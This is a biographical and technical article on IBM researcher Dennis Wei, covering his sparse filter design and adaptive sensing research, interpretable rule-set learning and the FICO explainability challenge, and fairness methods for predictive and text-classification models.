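# Dennis Wei: from signal processing at MIT to trustworthy AI at IBM Research

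## Education, early signal-processing research and posts at IBM

Dennis Wei is a machine-learning researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He works on trustworthy machine learning, which includes building predictive models that people can understand and checking models for unfair or unsafe outputs. His current research in this field is on explaining and changing large language models, the neural networks that generate text in reply to a prompt. He trained in signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from measurements such as sound, radio and radar, and much of his early research was on doing this efficiently.

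Wei earned all four of his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and in physics in 2006, a Master of Engineering in 2007 and a Ph.D. in electrical engineering in 2011. His doctoral advisor was Alan Oppenheim of MIT's Digital Signal Processing Group. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship with Alfred Hero at the University of Michigan. Based on the affiliations on his papers, he moved to IBM between 2013, when he was still at Michigan, and April 2014. His latest recorded title, Research Staff Member in the Trustworthy AI department of IBM Research, dates from 2021 or later. He was still publishing with IBM colleagues in 2026. In a curriculum vitae dated May 26, the IBM Fellow Kush Varshney (2026) lists him as a co-author of a paper for a conference that July.

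His master's thesis, finished in December 2006, was about how often to measure a signal. The classical theory sets one sampling rate for a whole recording, based on its highest frequency. Speech and music change from moment to moment, so a single rate wastes samples on passages that vary slowly. In *Adaptation*, a summary of his research on sampling and sensing, Wei defines "local bandwidth" in two ways. One uses a filter whose cutoff frequency varies with time, and the other stretches and compresses the time axis of an ordinary band-limited signal. Each has a method for sampling more slowly where the signal allows it and then reconstructing the signal.

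### Filters with few coefficients

Wei's doctoral research was about reducing the computation needed to run discrete-time filters. A discrete-time filter takes in a stream of numbers, such as samples of a radio signal. In the form Wei studied, it computes each output as a weighted sum of recent inputs, and the weights are called coefficients. Engineers have usually measured a filter's complexity by its total number of coefficients. In *Design of Discrete-Time Filters for Efficient Implementation*, Wei (2011) counted only the non-zero ones, because a circuit can skip the multiplication and addition for a zero coefficient, which saves power and chip area. The same mathematics describes a row of sensors whose readings a receiver weights and adds, and a sensor with zero weight can be removed. Having few non-zero or active parts is called sparsity.

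He also considered a finer measure of complexity, the number of bits needed to write the coefficients. Multiplying by 15 takes three additions in ordinary binary arithmetic, but only one subtraction if the designer writes 15 as 16 − 1.

The sparse design problem fits on one line:

minimize ‖b‖₀ subject to (b − c)ᵀQ(b − c) ≤ γ

Here b is the vector of N coefficients the designer chooses, and ‖b‖₀ is how many of them are non-zero. The vector c is the best-performing filter when every coefficient may be non-zero. The symmetric, positive definite matrix Q determines how much performance a filter loses by departing from c, and γ is the most loss the designer will accept. Geometrically, the acceptable filters fill an ellipsoid centered on c, and the task is to find the point in it with the most zeros.

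Wei showed that this formula covers three standard problems: approximating a desired frequency response, estimating one signal from another, and detecting a known signal in noise. Detection requires a minimum signal-to-noise ratio, which does not have the quadratic form above, but he proved that this constraint and the quadratic one allow exactly the same choices of which coefficients to set to zero.

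The problem resembles compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that the signal is sparse. In filter design, however, sparsity is the goal, so a solution with many tiny but non-zero coefficients is of little use.

### An easy case and a hard one

When Q is diagonal, with non-zero entries only on the main diagonal, setting coefficient n to zero adds Qₙₙcₙ² to the loss, regardless of the other coefficients. The designer sorts the coefficients by this increase and zeroes them, smallest increase first, for as long as the total stays within the allowed loss.

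In an invented example, Q is the identity matrix, c = (3, 1, 0.5) and γ = 1.3. Zeroing each coefficient on its own adds 9, 1 and 0.25 respectively to the squared error. Zeroing the last two adds 1.25, which is within the allowance γ, while zeroing the first far exceeds it. The sparsest filter is therefore (3, 0, 0), with one nonzero coefficient.

When Q has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the losses from dropping individual coefficients can't simply be added, because the remaining coefficients can shift to make up for a missing one. Suppose the two coefficients are c = (1, 1), and Q has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If the designer zeroes the second coefficient and raises the first to 1.9, the loss is 0.19. By symmetry, dropping only the first also gives a loss of 0.19. Dropping both gives a loss of 3.8, ten times the sum of the separate losses, because no coefficient is left to compensate.

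The loss therefore depends on the whole set of coefficients. For a set Z, the loss after the best readjustment of the rest is c_Zᵀ((Q⁻¹)_ZZ)⁻¹c_Z, where the subscripts denote the entries for Z. This is simple to compute for any one set, but there are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose 30 coefficients out of 60.

A suitable rotation of the axes makes any symmetric matrix diagonal, but this doesn't provide a shortcut because a rotation mixes the coefficients, and a vector with many zeros in the new axes may have none in the old ones. Wei proved that the only invertible linear transformations that always preserve the ranking of vectors by sparsity are rescalings and reorderings of the coefficients, which cannot make a dense matrix diagonal.

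### Relaxations and branch-and-bound

To solve the general case exactly, Wei rewrote it as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. He paired each coefficient bₙ with a variable iₙ that is either 0 or 1. The constraint |bₙ| ≤ Bₙiₙ, with Bₙ a sufficiently large constant, forces bₙ to be zero when iₙ is 0. Minimizing the number of non-zero coefficients then means minimizing the sum of the iₙ.

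Branch-and-bound is an exact search through the settings of those switches. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen switch off and one with it on, then splits each case again. For each case, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the number of non-zero coefficients a filter can have. If it has already found a filter with six, it discards any case with a lower bound of six or more without splitting it further, because that case cannot contain a better filter. When the bounds are weak, the algorithm has to try nearly every setting, so most of Wei's effort went into the bounds.

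The bounds come from relaxations, which are easier versions of a problem whose solutions bound the best possible value of the original. The usual choice, linear relaxation, lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. Wei derived the tightest version of it and showed that, once the algorithm has set aside the coefficients that cannot be zero, the bound on the remaining N is never more than N/2, rounded up. With 60 remaining coefficients, the bound is at most 30, even if the true answer is 45.

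His alternative, diagonal relaxation, replaces Q with a diagonal matrix D, chosen so that the loss computed with D never exceeds the true loss. Every acceptable filter stays acceptable, a few unacceptable ones are also accepted, and sorting solves the new problem. Finding the best D is a tractable optimization problem. The relaxation works better when Q is close to diagonal or the ellipsoid is not too elongated. For the coupled pair above, the best D has 0.1 in each diagonal place, so the computed loss from zeroing both coefficients is 0.2, while the true loss is 3.8. Neither relaxation is always better than the other. Wei constructed a family of problems in which the linear bound is exact and the diagonal one is zero.

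He tested the search on random problems with 60 coefficients, using 100 problems for each setting. On the roundest ellipsoids, diagonal relaxations cut the average solution time 27-fold in one family of problems and more than a hundredfold in another. They took more time than they saved on the most elongated ellipsoids in the first family. Linear relaxations generally did not help.

The same experiments also tested a method that needs much less computation, which Wei called successive thinning. It sets to zero whichever single coefficient uses up the least of the allowance, readjusts the others, and repeats until no further zero fits. It never reconsiders a choice, and outside special cases it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, but its filters had on average at most about 5% more non-zero coefficients than the optimum, and in several settings the excess was a fraction of a percent. Only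 the exact search could establish this. That is a good part of the exact search's value, because an engineer with little computing power can use the quick method and know roughly how far its filters are from the optimum.

One of the design examples was an equalizer for television broadcasts. A broadcast signal reaches the receiver along several paths, so delayed copies of it overlap, and an equalizer is a filter that undoes the overlap. Wei simplified a test channel for high-definition television by halving the delays and using real-valued amplitudes. With a 55-coefficient equalizer and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels (dB), allowing 0.1 dB more mean-squared error nearly halved the number of non-zero coefficients. Allowing 0.2 dB more, an increase of about 5%, cut it to about a third of the original. Other researchers had found similar savings with approximate methods, and the exact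 search confirmed them.

Equalizers of 82 and 109 coefficients were harder, and the relative savings were smaller. Wei capped the search at an hour. Some cases did not finish, but the algorithm still returned a working filter and a limit on how far it could be from the best one. He judged exact sparse design practical up to perhaps 80 or 100 coefficients. Minimizing bits was much harder, and his software could not solve most problems with more than a few tens of coefficients within a few hours.

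### How the thesis developed

Wei did the research for the last technical chapter of his thesis first. He started from a master's thesis by Tom Baran, a member of the same group, on sparse filters whose largest error at any frequency must stay below a limit. Wei initially developed successive thinning as an alternative to Baran's method.

The results in that setting were mixed. For one low-pass filter, the best design repeats a pattern of two non-zero coefficients followed by a zero, which a rival approximate algorithm found on its own. With 81 non-zero coefficients, this pattern reduces the error to −127.1 dB, while Wei's best algorithm reached only −109.9 dB. For a less specialized filter from the same paper as the rival algorithm, with a 25 dB error requirement, his thinning methods needed 121 non-zero coefficients, compared with 173 for the rival and 205 for the standard Parks–McClellan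 design.

Oppenheim suggested that Wei add bits to the scope of his research. Reading about filters with restricted coefficient values gave Wei the idea of enclosing one shape in a simpler one, and he gradually moved toward quadratic limits on error, which proved much easier to analyze. A remark by Petros Boufounos at a group meeting prompted him to extend the work to estimation and detection. The diagonal relaxation came after that, followed by most of the bit-saving designs.

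Wei ended his list of future work with applications outside signal processing. Subset selection in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a few of the available variables, has the same mathematical form because it seeks few non-zero coefficients while limiting squared error. He more tentatively suggested portfolio optimization, where an investor may want to hold few assets while limiting variance, a quadratic function of the holdings.

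### Spending a sensing budget at Michigan

With Hero, Wei turned from the resources needed to process a signal to those needed to acquire it. A radar looking for a few targets in a wide field has limited energy, and if it scans everything evenly, most of that energy goes to empty space. Wei points out in *Adaptation* that compressive sensing has the same weakness, because it fixes its measurements in advance and uses much of its resources where there is no signal.

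The remedy is to allocate the energy in stages. For example, with one target among 100 positions and 100 units of energy (the numbers are invented), an even scan gives each position one unit. A two-stage scheme could spread 50 units evenly, then divide the other 50 among the ten positions that look most promising. If the target is among those ten, it receives 5.5 units. If noise hid it in the first stage, it gets only half a unit, less than in the even scan. A good policy has to balance the benefit of concentrating energy against the risk of missing the target, and this gets more complicated with each added stage.

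Wei and Hero formulated the choice as a dynamic program, a method for making a sequence of decisions in which each affects later options. Solving such a program exactly is usually infeasible, so they used open-loop feedback control. At each stage, this method allocates the whole remaining budget as if no new information would arrive, carries out the first step, and then plans again using the new measurements. Their policies are optimal for two stages and improve steadily as the number of stages grows.

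Wei called the improvement over non-adaptive sensing in simulations "dramatic", and the gains over other recent adaptive methods reached several decibels. The gain depends on the signal's sparsity and its strength relative to the noise, and in later papers the two derived guaranteed minimum gains in terms of both. As the signal-to-noise ratio rises, performance approaches that of an imaginary observer who knows from the start where the signals are.

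Wei and Hero also adapted the method to search the radio spectrum for occupied or free frequencies. They worked with Gregory Newstadt to extend it to moving targets, which are harder to find because a target can move into a position that was empty a moment ago.

### Early projects at IBM, and honors

Wei lists sparse filter design, adaptive sampling and health insurance as past research areas on his home page. He also worked on public health early in his time at IBM. Varshney's list of their joint publications includes a 2015 article on the data problems of responding to the 2014 Ebola outbreak and a 2019 study of which primates might be sources of Zika infection.

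As a student, Wei held a scholarship from the Siebel Scholars program and a memorial fellowship at MIT. In 2013 he received a Notable Paper Award at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS), and he co-authored the best student paper at CAMSAP, an IEEE workshop on multi-sensor processing. He received an honorable mention for best paper at the 2015 SIAM International Conference on Data Mining, probably for a joint paper with Varshney, who lists an honorable mention from the same meeting. Wei was a co-winner of the FICO Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018, and in 2021 he and Varshney received IBM's Corporate Technical Award for Trustworthy AI. He is a senior member of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers.

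## Learning decision rules short enough to read

Banks deciding on loans and doctors making diagnoses often need a yes-or-no prediction. Machine-learning models can learn to make these predictions from past cases, but many accurate models combine a hundred or more decision trees, too many for a loan officer to follow. At IBM, Wei worked on classifiers that a person can read in full. The difficulty is deciding how much accuracy to give up to keep them short.

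The classifiers are rule sets. A rule set consists of clauses, each with one or more conditions, and it predicts yes if a case meets every condition in at least one clause. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) gives an example with two clauses, in which an applicant is high-risk if they have fewer than five accounts, or if they have seven or more accounts and over $1,000 of debt. The clauses have no order, so a reader can check each one separately. In an if–else chain, by contrast, the fourth rule applies only if the first three have failed, so the reader has to keep all of them in mind.

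Sanjeeb Dash and Oktay Günlük, Wei's colleagues in Yorktown Heights, both used integer programming to build readable models. Dash co-wrote a 2014 paper with Varshney and Dmitry Malioutov on screening for rule learning, and Günlük later co-wrote work on optimal decision trees. Wei had already attempted the same problem in 2016 with Guolong Su, Varshney and Malioutov. Their method fixed the number of clauses in advance and found approximate solutions by splitting the problem into smaller ones and rounding fractional answers.

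### Choosing the clauses

The 2018 method first turns the data into yes/no conditions. For a numerical feature such as debt, it creates conditions for being above and below each of a series of thresholds. In one credit dataset, 23 features became 347 conditions. Any combination of conditions is a possible clause, so there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible clauses.

If a computer could list them all, the best rule set would be the solution of an integer program:

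minimize Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σₖ nₖwₖ

subject to ξᵢ + (the sum of wₖ over clauses covering i) ≥ 1 and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every positive case i, and Σₖ cₖwₖ ≤ C

Here wₖ is 1 if the rule set includes clause k and 0 if not, and nₖ is the number of negative cases that clause k wrongly covers. The variable ξᵢ is 1 when no chosen clause covers positive case i. The complexity cₖ of a clause is one plus its number of conditions, and C is the user's limit on the total complexity of the chosen clauses. The program minimizes the sum of missed positives and wrongly covered negatives while keeping the rule set within that limit.

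Column generation avoids the full list. It starts with a few clauses, or none, and lets each wₖ be a fraction, which gives a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. The solution comes with a price μᵢ for each positive case, which measures how much error the program would save if that case needed no covering. It also gives a price λ for each unit of length. With these prices, the algorithm can calculate whether a clause that is not yet on the list would help. The clause's "reduced cost" is

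nₖ − (the sum of μᵢ over the positives it covers) + λcₖ

If a clause's reduced cost is negative, adding the clause may lower the error. Finding the clause with the lowest reduced cost is a second integer program, but it has only one on/off variable for each condition and one variable for each case, so the algorithm never has to list all the clauses. The algorithm adds that clause and solves the linear program again, which updates the reduced costs. It repeats this until the lowest reduced cost is zero or more, because then no missing clause can improve the linear program's solution. It then picks the best whole-number selection from the clauses it has generated.

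An invented example has four positive cases, four negative ones, a length limit of 5 and only two available clauses. Clause A counts 2 toward the limit and covers three positives and no negatives. Clause B counts 3 and covers the fourth positive and one negative. With no clauses, the error is 4, each positive has a dual value of 1, and the length limit has a dual value of 0. The reduced cost of A is 0 − 3 = −3, and that of B is 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm adds A. One error remains. The dual values of the three covered positives fall to 0, but that of the fourth stays at 1, so the reduced cost of B is still 0 and the search stops. Adding B would fit within the limit, but it would only replace a missed positive with a wrongly covered negative.

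The linear program is a relaxation like those in Wei's thesis, so its optimal value, rounded up, is a lower bound on the error of every rule set within the length limit. In the example the bound is 1, so A alone is optimal. Stopping the search early gives a weaker bound. Each clause adds at least 2 to the length, so at most C/2 new clauses can fit, and none can reduce the error by more than the size of the lowest reduced cost. Stopping the example before adding A would give a bound of 4 − 2.5 × 3 = −3.5, which is useless because errors cannot be negative.

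In practice, these guarantees hold only for small datasets, with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred conditions. On larger datasets, the search for a new clause often runs out of time. The algorithm then works on random samples of the data or uses a quick approximate search over clauses of up to five conditions, and it no longer provides a limit on how far the result is from the optimum. On a small blood-transfusion dataset, Dash and colleagues certified that their rule set was within 0.7% of the optimum at a length limit of 15.

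Even then, the optimum is for a slightly distorted count of errors, in which a negative case covered by two clauses counts twice. In a journal version of the work, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) proved that optimizing this count can give a rule set arbitrarily worse than the best one. Suppose there are 100 positives, and each of 100 clauses covers one of them plus the same two negatives. Using every clause makes two mistakes but counts as 200, so an empty rule set that misses all 100 positives scores better. This problem did not appear on real data. On the large Adult dataset, rule sets built with either count were 82.8% accurate on new cases, and the distorted count took about 2 seconds to solve, compared with 279 for the true one.

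### Accuracy against length

Dash and colleagues tested column generation on 16 datasets, 15 of them from a public repository at UC Irvine. They compared it with three recent methods that also control length: Bayesian Rule Sets and two algorithms from Wei's 2016 paper, alternating minimization and block coordinate descent. By varying the length limit, they traced a curve of accuracy against length for each method. Column generation had the best curve throughout on 8 datasets, while each of the other methods was best or tied for best on one or two.

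A second experiment used the length that seemed likely to give the highest accuracy. It added RIPPER, a 1995 rule learner that was still among the most accurate, and random forests, which average many decision trees and are not readable. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out cases, with total length in parentheses.

| Dataset | Column generation | RIPPER | Alternating minimization | Random forest |
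|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 71.7 (13.3) | 71.8 (88.1) | 71.2 (8.7) | 73.1 |
| Bank marketing | 90.0 (9.9) | 89.9 (56.4) | 90.0 (6.8) | 88.7 |
| MAGIC telescope | 85.3 (93.0) | 84.5 (177.3) | 80.7 (11.5) | 86.6 |
| Heart disease | 78.9 (11.3) | 79.3 (16.0) | 72.9 (11.5) | 82.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0 (32.0) | 98.2 (32.9) | 84.3 (24.9) | 98.8 |

Column generation improved on RIPPER mostly by producing shorter rule sets, particularly on the larger datasets. On the credit data, it came within 0.1 points of RIPPER's accuracy with rule sets less than a sixth as long. Tic-tac-toe has an exact answer, the eight ways to get three in a row, and column generation was the only method to find it every time. That answer has a length of 32, counting eight clauses and the 24 conditions in them.

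Column generation was less accurate than other methods on some datasets. On Musk, which has over 3,400 yes/no conditions, it scored 95.6%, while alternating minimization scored 96.9%. On a dataset of liver patients, it scored 69.6% with a rule set of length 11, while both of Wei's older algorithms scored 71.5% with no rules, by giving every patient the same answer. Choosing the length automatically was also a weakness. On the heart data, the best length gave 81.3% accuracy, but the automatic choice gave 78.9%.

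The three reviews that NIPS published with *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) were all favorable but raised several problems. One reviewer noticed that the program as written allowed ξᵢ to be negative, so covering a positive example several times would have lowered the error count. The final version rules this out. The same reviewer called the credit example "kind of useless" without an explanation of its features, and asked for actual bounds. The authors added an explanation and the transfusion result.

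Another reviewer thought five minutes of computing was too short, since a bank would wait days for good fraud rules. The authors replied in the final text that they had to run the algorithm many times and wanted to show that integer programming could work with limited computing. They kept the five-minute limit, so the experiments don't show whether longer runs would produce better rules. The same reviewer suspected that finding the best new clause was NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and Lawless and colleagues later proved this. The third reviewer objected that truly large problems would be too much for the solvers. That is still partly true, because the method can handle large datasets by sampling, but it then loses its guarantees.

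### Rules as ingredients in regression

A rule set gives only a yes or no, but a lender may want a probability, and an insurer an estimate of next year's medical costs. *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (2019), which Wei wrote with Dash, Günlük and another IBM researcher, Tian Gao, uses clauses as features in a regression. Each clause has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the clauses a case meets. The sum is the prediction in linear regression and determines a probability in logistic regression. A penalty on the weights, larger for longer clauses, keeps most of them at zero.

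Column generation works here too, but it uses the model's current errors instead of prices to choose new clauses. If the model underestimates costs for older smokers, for example, a clause that picks them out will reduce the error, and the algorithm adds it if the improvement exceeds the penalty. It then refits all the weights, so it can shrink or drop earlier clauses. Boosting, a common way to build such models, leaves earlier clauses unchanged.

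The researchers used the same 16 classification datasets and 8 for regression. They mainly compared their method with RuleFit, which extracts many candidate rules from hundreds of decision trees before fitting any weights. For classification, RuleFit's models were three to four times as complex as the new method's. The version of the new method that also used the original numerical features had the best average rank for accuracy in both classification and regression, but most of the differences in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant.

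RuleFit did better on some regression problems. On the Bike dataset, it explained 83% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 69% for the new method. The most accurate of the new models were also often long, some with the equivalent of hundreds of rules. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that this raises a question about interpretability, but answered that a few tens of rules often come close to the best accuracy and that a reader can start with the largest weights. Such models are still harder to read than a rule set with two clauses.

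### Limits on unequal error rates

The 2023 journal version added fairness. Its lead author, Connor Lawless, was at Cornell University, where Günlük had moved from IBM. Lawless and colleagues made fairness a constraint in the integer program, whereas other methods change the training data or the finished model's scores. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the share of positives that the rule set misses may not differ between two groups by more than ε. In hiring, this standard, called equality of opportunity, gives qualified men and women nearly the same chance of an offer. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also limits the gap in false positives.

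Recording a covered positive as missed adds to the error, so minimizing the error normally prevents it. With a fairness limit, however, the solver could meet the limit by recording false misses in the group with fewer misses. Lawless and colleagues therefore added another constraint that sets ξᵢ to zero whenever a chosen clause covers case i.

They compared the method with three other fair classifiers on three datasets, and it had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on two. When the allowed gap was below 2.5 percentage points, it beat the others on all three. Without fairness limits, however, its rules were 82.5% accurate on Adult, while one of the logistic regression methods reached 85.2%.

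Their example from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows how much fairness limits reduced accuracy in one case. A rule set learned without these limits was 67.2% accurate, but its false negative rates differed by 20 points between Black and white defendants and its false positive rates by 22. When gaps of up to 5 points were allowed, accuracy fell to 65.1% and the gaps fell to 1 and 3.4 points.

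Because the rules are short, a reader can see how they achieve this. The fairer rule set has separate clauses for Black defendants and everyone else, so it reduces the gap in errors by treating people differently by race. Lawless and colleagues noticed that neither rule set ever predicts that a Black woman will reoffend, so both miss every Black woman who does. They proposed constraints on each combination of race and sex. They also reported that small changes in the training data can produce a different rule set, so although a short rule set fully describes how the model decides, it may be only one of several plausible accounts of the data.

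### The FICO challenge

The method was publicly tested in the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge run by FICO, whose credit scores inform most US lending decisions. The challenge launched in December 2017, according to the trade publication BigDATAwire (2018). FICO (2018) publicized it in April 2018 with partners including MIT, Oxford and Berkeley.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), a team led from Duke University, described the data in a later article on their entry, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. The roughly 10,000 records came from homeowners applying for credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict from 23 features of an applicant's credit history whether the person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The records covered only people whom an undisclosed screening rule had marked as at risk of default, so the results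 may not carry over to ordinary applicants.

The judges considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to go through. FICO reported that the winning team, Wei and his IBM colleagues, had the highest score on this test. Second place went to NYU Tandon's team of two undergraduates, Steffen Holter and Oscar Gomez, and their professor, Enrico Bertini. Duke received a separate FICO Recognition Award.

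Lawless and colleagues identify the winning entry as a rule set that column generation had learned. It predicts that an applicant will repay in either of two cases:

- The applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of 70 or more (higher is better), and revolving debt of at most 63% of the credit limit.
- The applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 76 or more, and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit.

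Anyone can apply these rules by hand and find their oddities. For an applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 80 and debt at 70% of the limit, the second clause predicts repayment. If the applicant adds one more satisfactory account, neither clause applies, and the prediction changes to default.

Chen and colleagues at Duke argue that lending models must avoid this kind of reversal, and they built their own model to prevent it for the features where FICO specified a direction. The model groups related features into subscores, as traditional credit scores do, combines these into an overall risk, and displays every step interactively. In their 2018 workshop paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, they also argue that rules do not suit datasets with many real-valued features. The reversal supports this criticism because it comes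 from a sharp cutoff between 22 and 23 accounts.

### Replacing black boxes or explaining them

Cynthia Rudin, a member of the Duke team, argued more broadly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should replace unreadable models with interpretable ones when the stakes are high. A common alternative is to keep the unreadable model and add a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for its output after the fact. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. It may also rely on different features. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, an explanation of it could be based on race, which is correlated with both, even though the model never uses race.

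Rudin also disputes the main reason for tolerating black boxes, their higher accuracy. She argues that there is often no significant difference on structured data with meaningful features. The IBM experiments partly support this. Random forests had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 16 datasets, but beat column generation there by only 0.3 to 3.6 points. The gap on the credit data was 1.4 points.

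This matters for the test Rudin proposes in IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*. Under that test, people should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model is equally accurate. A strict reader could argue that the forest passes when compared with a short rule set, but that is harder to argue once weighted rules are an option. On the same credit data, the weighted rules of Wei and colleagues had an average squared error of 0.178 in their predicted probabilities, compared with 0.180 for boosted trees, a strong black-box method. The weighted rules needed the equivalent of about 52 rules, so the choice was partly between a very short model and a somewhat more accurate one that takes longer to read.

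Rudin and Joanna Radin later used the contest as evidence in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). They wrote that the challenge was to build a black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. But FICO described the task as creating models with both high accuracy and explainability, which does not require a black box. The winning IBM entry was also readable without a separate explanation, so Duke was not the only team to submit an interpretable model.

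The contest showed that expert judges found a two-clause rule set useful on a real lending problem, but it is weak evidence on whether interpretable models should replace black boxes in general. It used one dataset with a small number of meaningful features, and images or free text would be a much harder test. The scoring favored short rules because it rewarded explanations that were quick to read. The judges took the view of a data scientist, and a rejected applicant might want something else, such as advice on what to change.

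## Checking predictive models for unfair and unsafe outputs

Even a model short enough to read can treat groups unequally or give a strange answer to an unusual case, and many models are too long to read. Wei worked with Kush Varshney, Amit Dhurandhar, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and other IBM colleagues on methods for reducing discrimination and for finding the inputs where a model could do the most harm.

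By his own account, Varshney joined IBM in April 2010, shortly after finishing a Ph.D. at MIT, became a manager in December 2016 and has been an IBM Fellow since April 2024. He leads IBM Research's strategy on human-centered trustworthy AI, according to IBM's *Kush R Varshney, PhD*. Dhurandhar joined IBM as a postdoctoral researcher in 2009. He has been a principal research scientist and strategic lead for explainable AI since 2021, according to a 2024 press release from Marquis Who's Who, a biographical directory.

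### Changing the data, the training or the scores

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, that should not improperly influence decisions. A model can discriminate on them even when they are not among its inputs, because other features can stand in for them. Zip codes did this when US lenders refused mortgages in areas where mostly minorities lived. Removing protected attributes therefore often leaves discrimination in place and may hide it.

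Developers can make a model fairer by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's scores. Changed data works with any learning algorithm, and its owner can release it for others to use. Changing the training procedure, as Lawless and colleagues did for fair rule sets, works only for a particular algorithm. Changing the scores avoids retraining, which matters when training is expensive.

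Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, chose to change the data. Their method replaces each person's record with a randomly altered version, and it finds the probabilities of the alterations by solving this problem:

minimize Δ(altered data, original data)

subject to |P(Ŷ = y | d₁) / P(Ŷ = y | d₂) − 1| ≤ ε for every pair of groups and both outcomes, and E[δ | d, x, y] ≤ c for every kind of record

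A record consists of a protected group d, other features x and an outcome y, such as whether a bank approved a loan. Ŷ is the outcome after alteration. Δ measures how far the distribution of the altered data is from the original. The first constraint limits how much outcomes depend on the group. With ε = 0.1, neither outcome may be more than 10% more common in one group than in another. The second constraint uses c to limit the expected value of δ, a penalty that the user assigns to each change in a person's record. If changing an outcome has a penalty of 2 and c is 0.4, the method can change the outcome in at most 20% of the records subject to that limit.

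Without the second constraint, the method could replace everyone's record with a random draw from the whole population. This would preserve the distribution and remove all dependence on the group, but the bank would be judging applicants on other people's data. The limit applies to each kind of record separately because a limit on the average change would allow drastic changes to rare kinds.

For suitable choices of Δ, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the true optimum. The method needs a reliable estimate of how common each combination of features is, which restricts it to a few features with a few values each. It must also randomly alter new applicants' records, so two identical applicants can get different scores. This step uses the protected attribute, and Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that also uses it may count as disparate treatment, the legal term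 for basing decisions on such an attribute.

### What the changes cost

The researchers tested the method on 7,214 records from COMPAS and 32,561 from Adult. On COMPAS, models predicted reoffending from age, prior crimes and charge severity, with race as the protected attribute. On Adult, they predicted high income from age and education, with gender as the protected attribute. Logistic regression and random forests trained on the altered data had group differences close to the chosen limits of 0.05 and 0.1.

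Accuracy fell in every case, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The results appear only in plots whose scales span 0.04 to 0.08, so the losses cannot have been much larger. An earlier method, learning fair representations, lost less accuracy on COMPAS but barely reduced discrimination on Adult with its recommended settings. Calmon and colleagues did not claim to outperform it, because either method can trade accuracy for fairness. They measured accuracy against the original outcomes, so if those outcomes were biased, some of the loss is only disagreement with biased records.

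In an April 2017 version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the alterations to the COMPAS data used ε = 0.1 and treated both race and gender as protected. They lowered the recorded reoffending rate from 59.3% to 40.4% for Black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men. The rates for Black women (39.3%) and white women (36.7%) did not change. The men's rates were then about 10% higher than white women's, the largest gap the limit allowed.

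The researchers had set a prohibitive penalty on changing a non-reoffender to a reoffender, so nearly all the changes in outcome were from reoffender to non-reoffender. Nearly a third of the Black men who had reoffended became non-reoffenders in the altered data. This may be a reasonable correction if the records reflect unequal policing, but it hides real differences if they reflect behavior, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases. The researchers said they were showing only that such a change was technically feasible, but when they halved the distortion allowance, the solver found no solution with ε below about 0.2.

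### Measures that conflict

Calmon and colleagues aimed for similar outcome rates across groups. Other researchers want equal error rates, or want a given score to mean the same risk in every group. A model usually can't satisfy all three.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 people in group A reoffend, as do 20 of 100 in group B. A model flags 60 people in A, of whom 45 reoffend, and 20 in B, of whom 15 reoffend. In both groups, 75% of flagged people reoffend and the model misses a quarter of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 40 non-reoffenders in A, or 37.5%, and only 5 of 80 in B, or about 6%. Because the underlying rates differ, equalizing the false alarm rates would mean giving up one of the other two equalities. Even a perfect model would violate the standard of similar outcome rates, because it would flag 60 people in A and 20 in B. Someone therefore has to decide which inequality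 matters most in each application before the optimization begins.

### Fairness in text classifiers

*Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) later used equalized odds, a standard that limits gaps between groups in both false positives and false negatives. The researchers trained 14 pretrained language models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, to detect toxic text. They used the Jigsaw dataset, which contains comments on news articles, and HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared errors on texts that mention religion, race or gender with errors on texts that don't. If a model wrongly marks harmless comments about religion as toxic, for example, a moderation system may silence religious discussion.

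Fairness varied more than accuracy, even when the same model was retrained with only a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On HateXplain, the balanced accuracy of the largest model, DeBERTa-large, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, but its equalized-odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. (Balanced accuracy gives toxic and harmless texts equal weight. Plain accuracy can mislead because a model that calls every text in Jigsaw harmless is 92% accurate.) A comparison based on one training run per model could therefore easily pick the wrong model as fairer.

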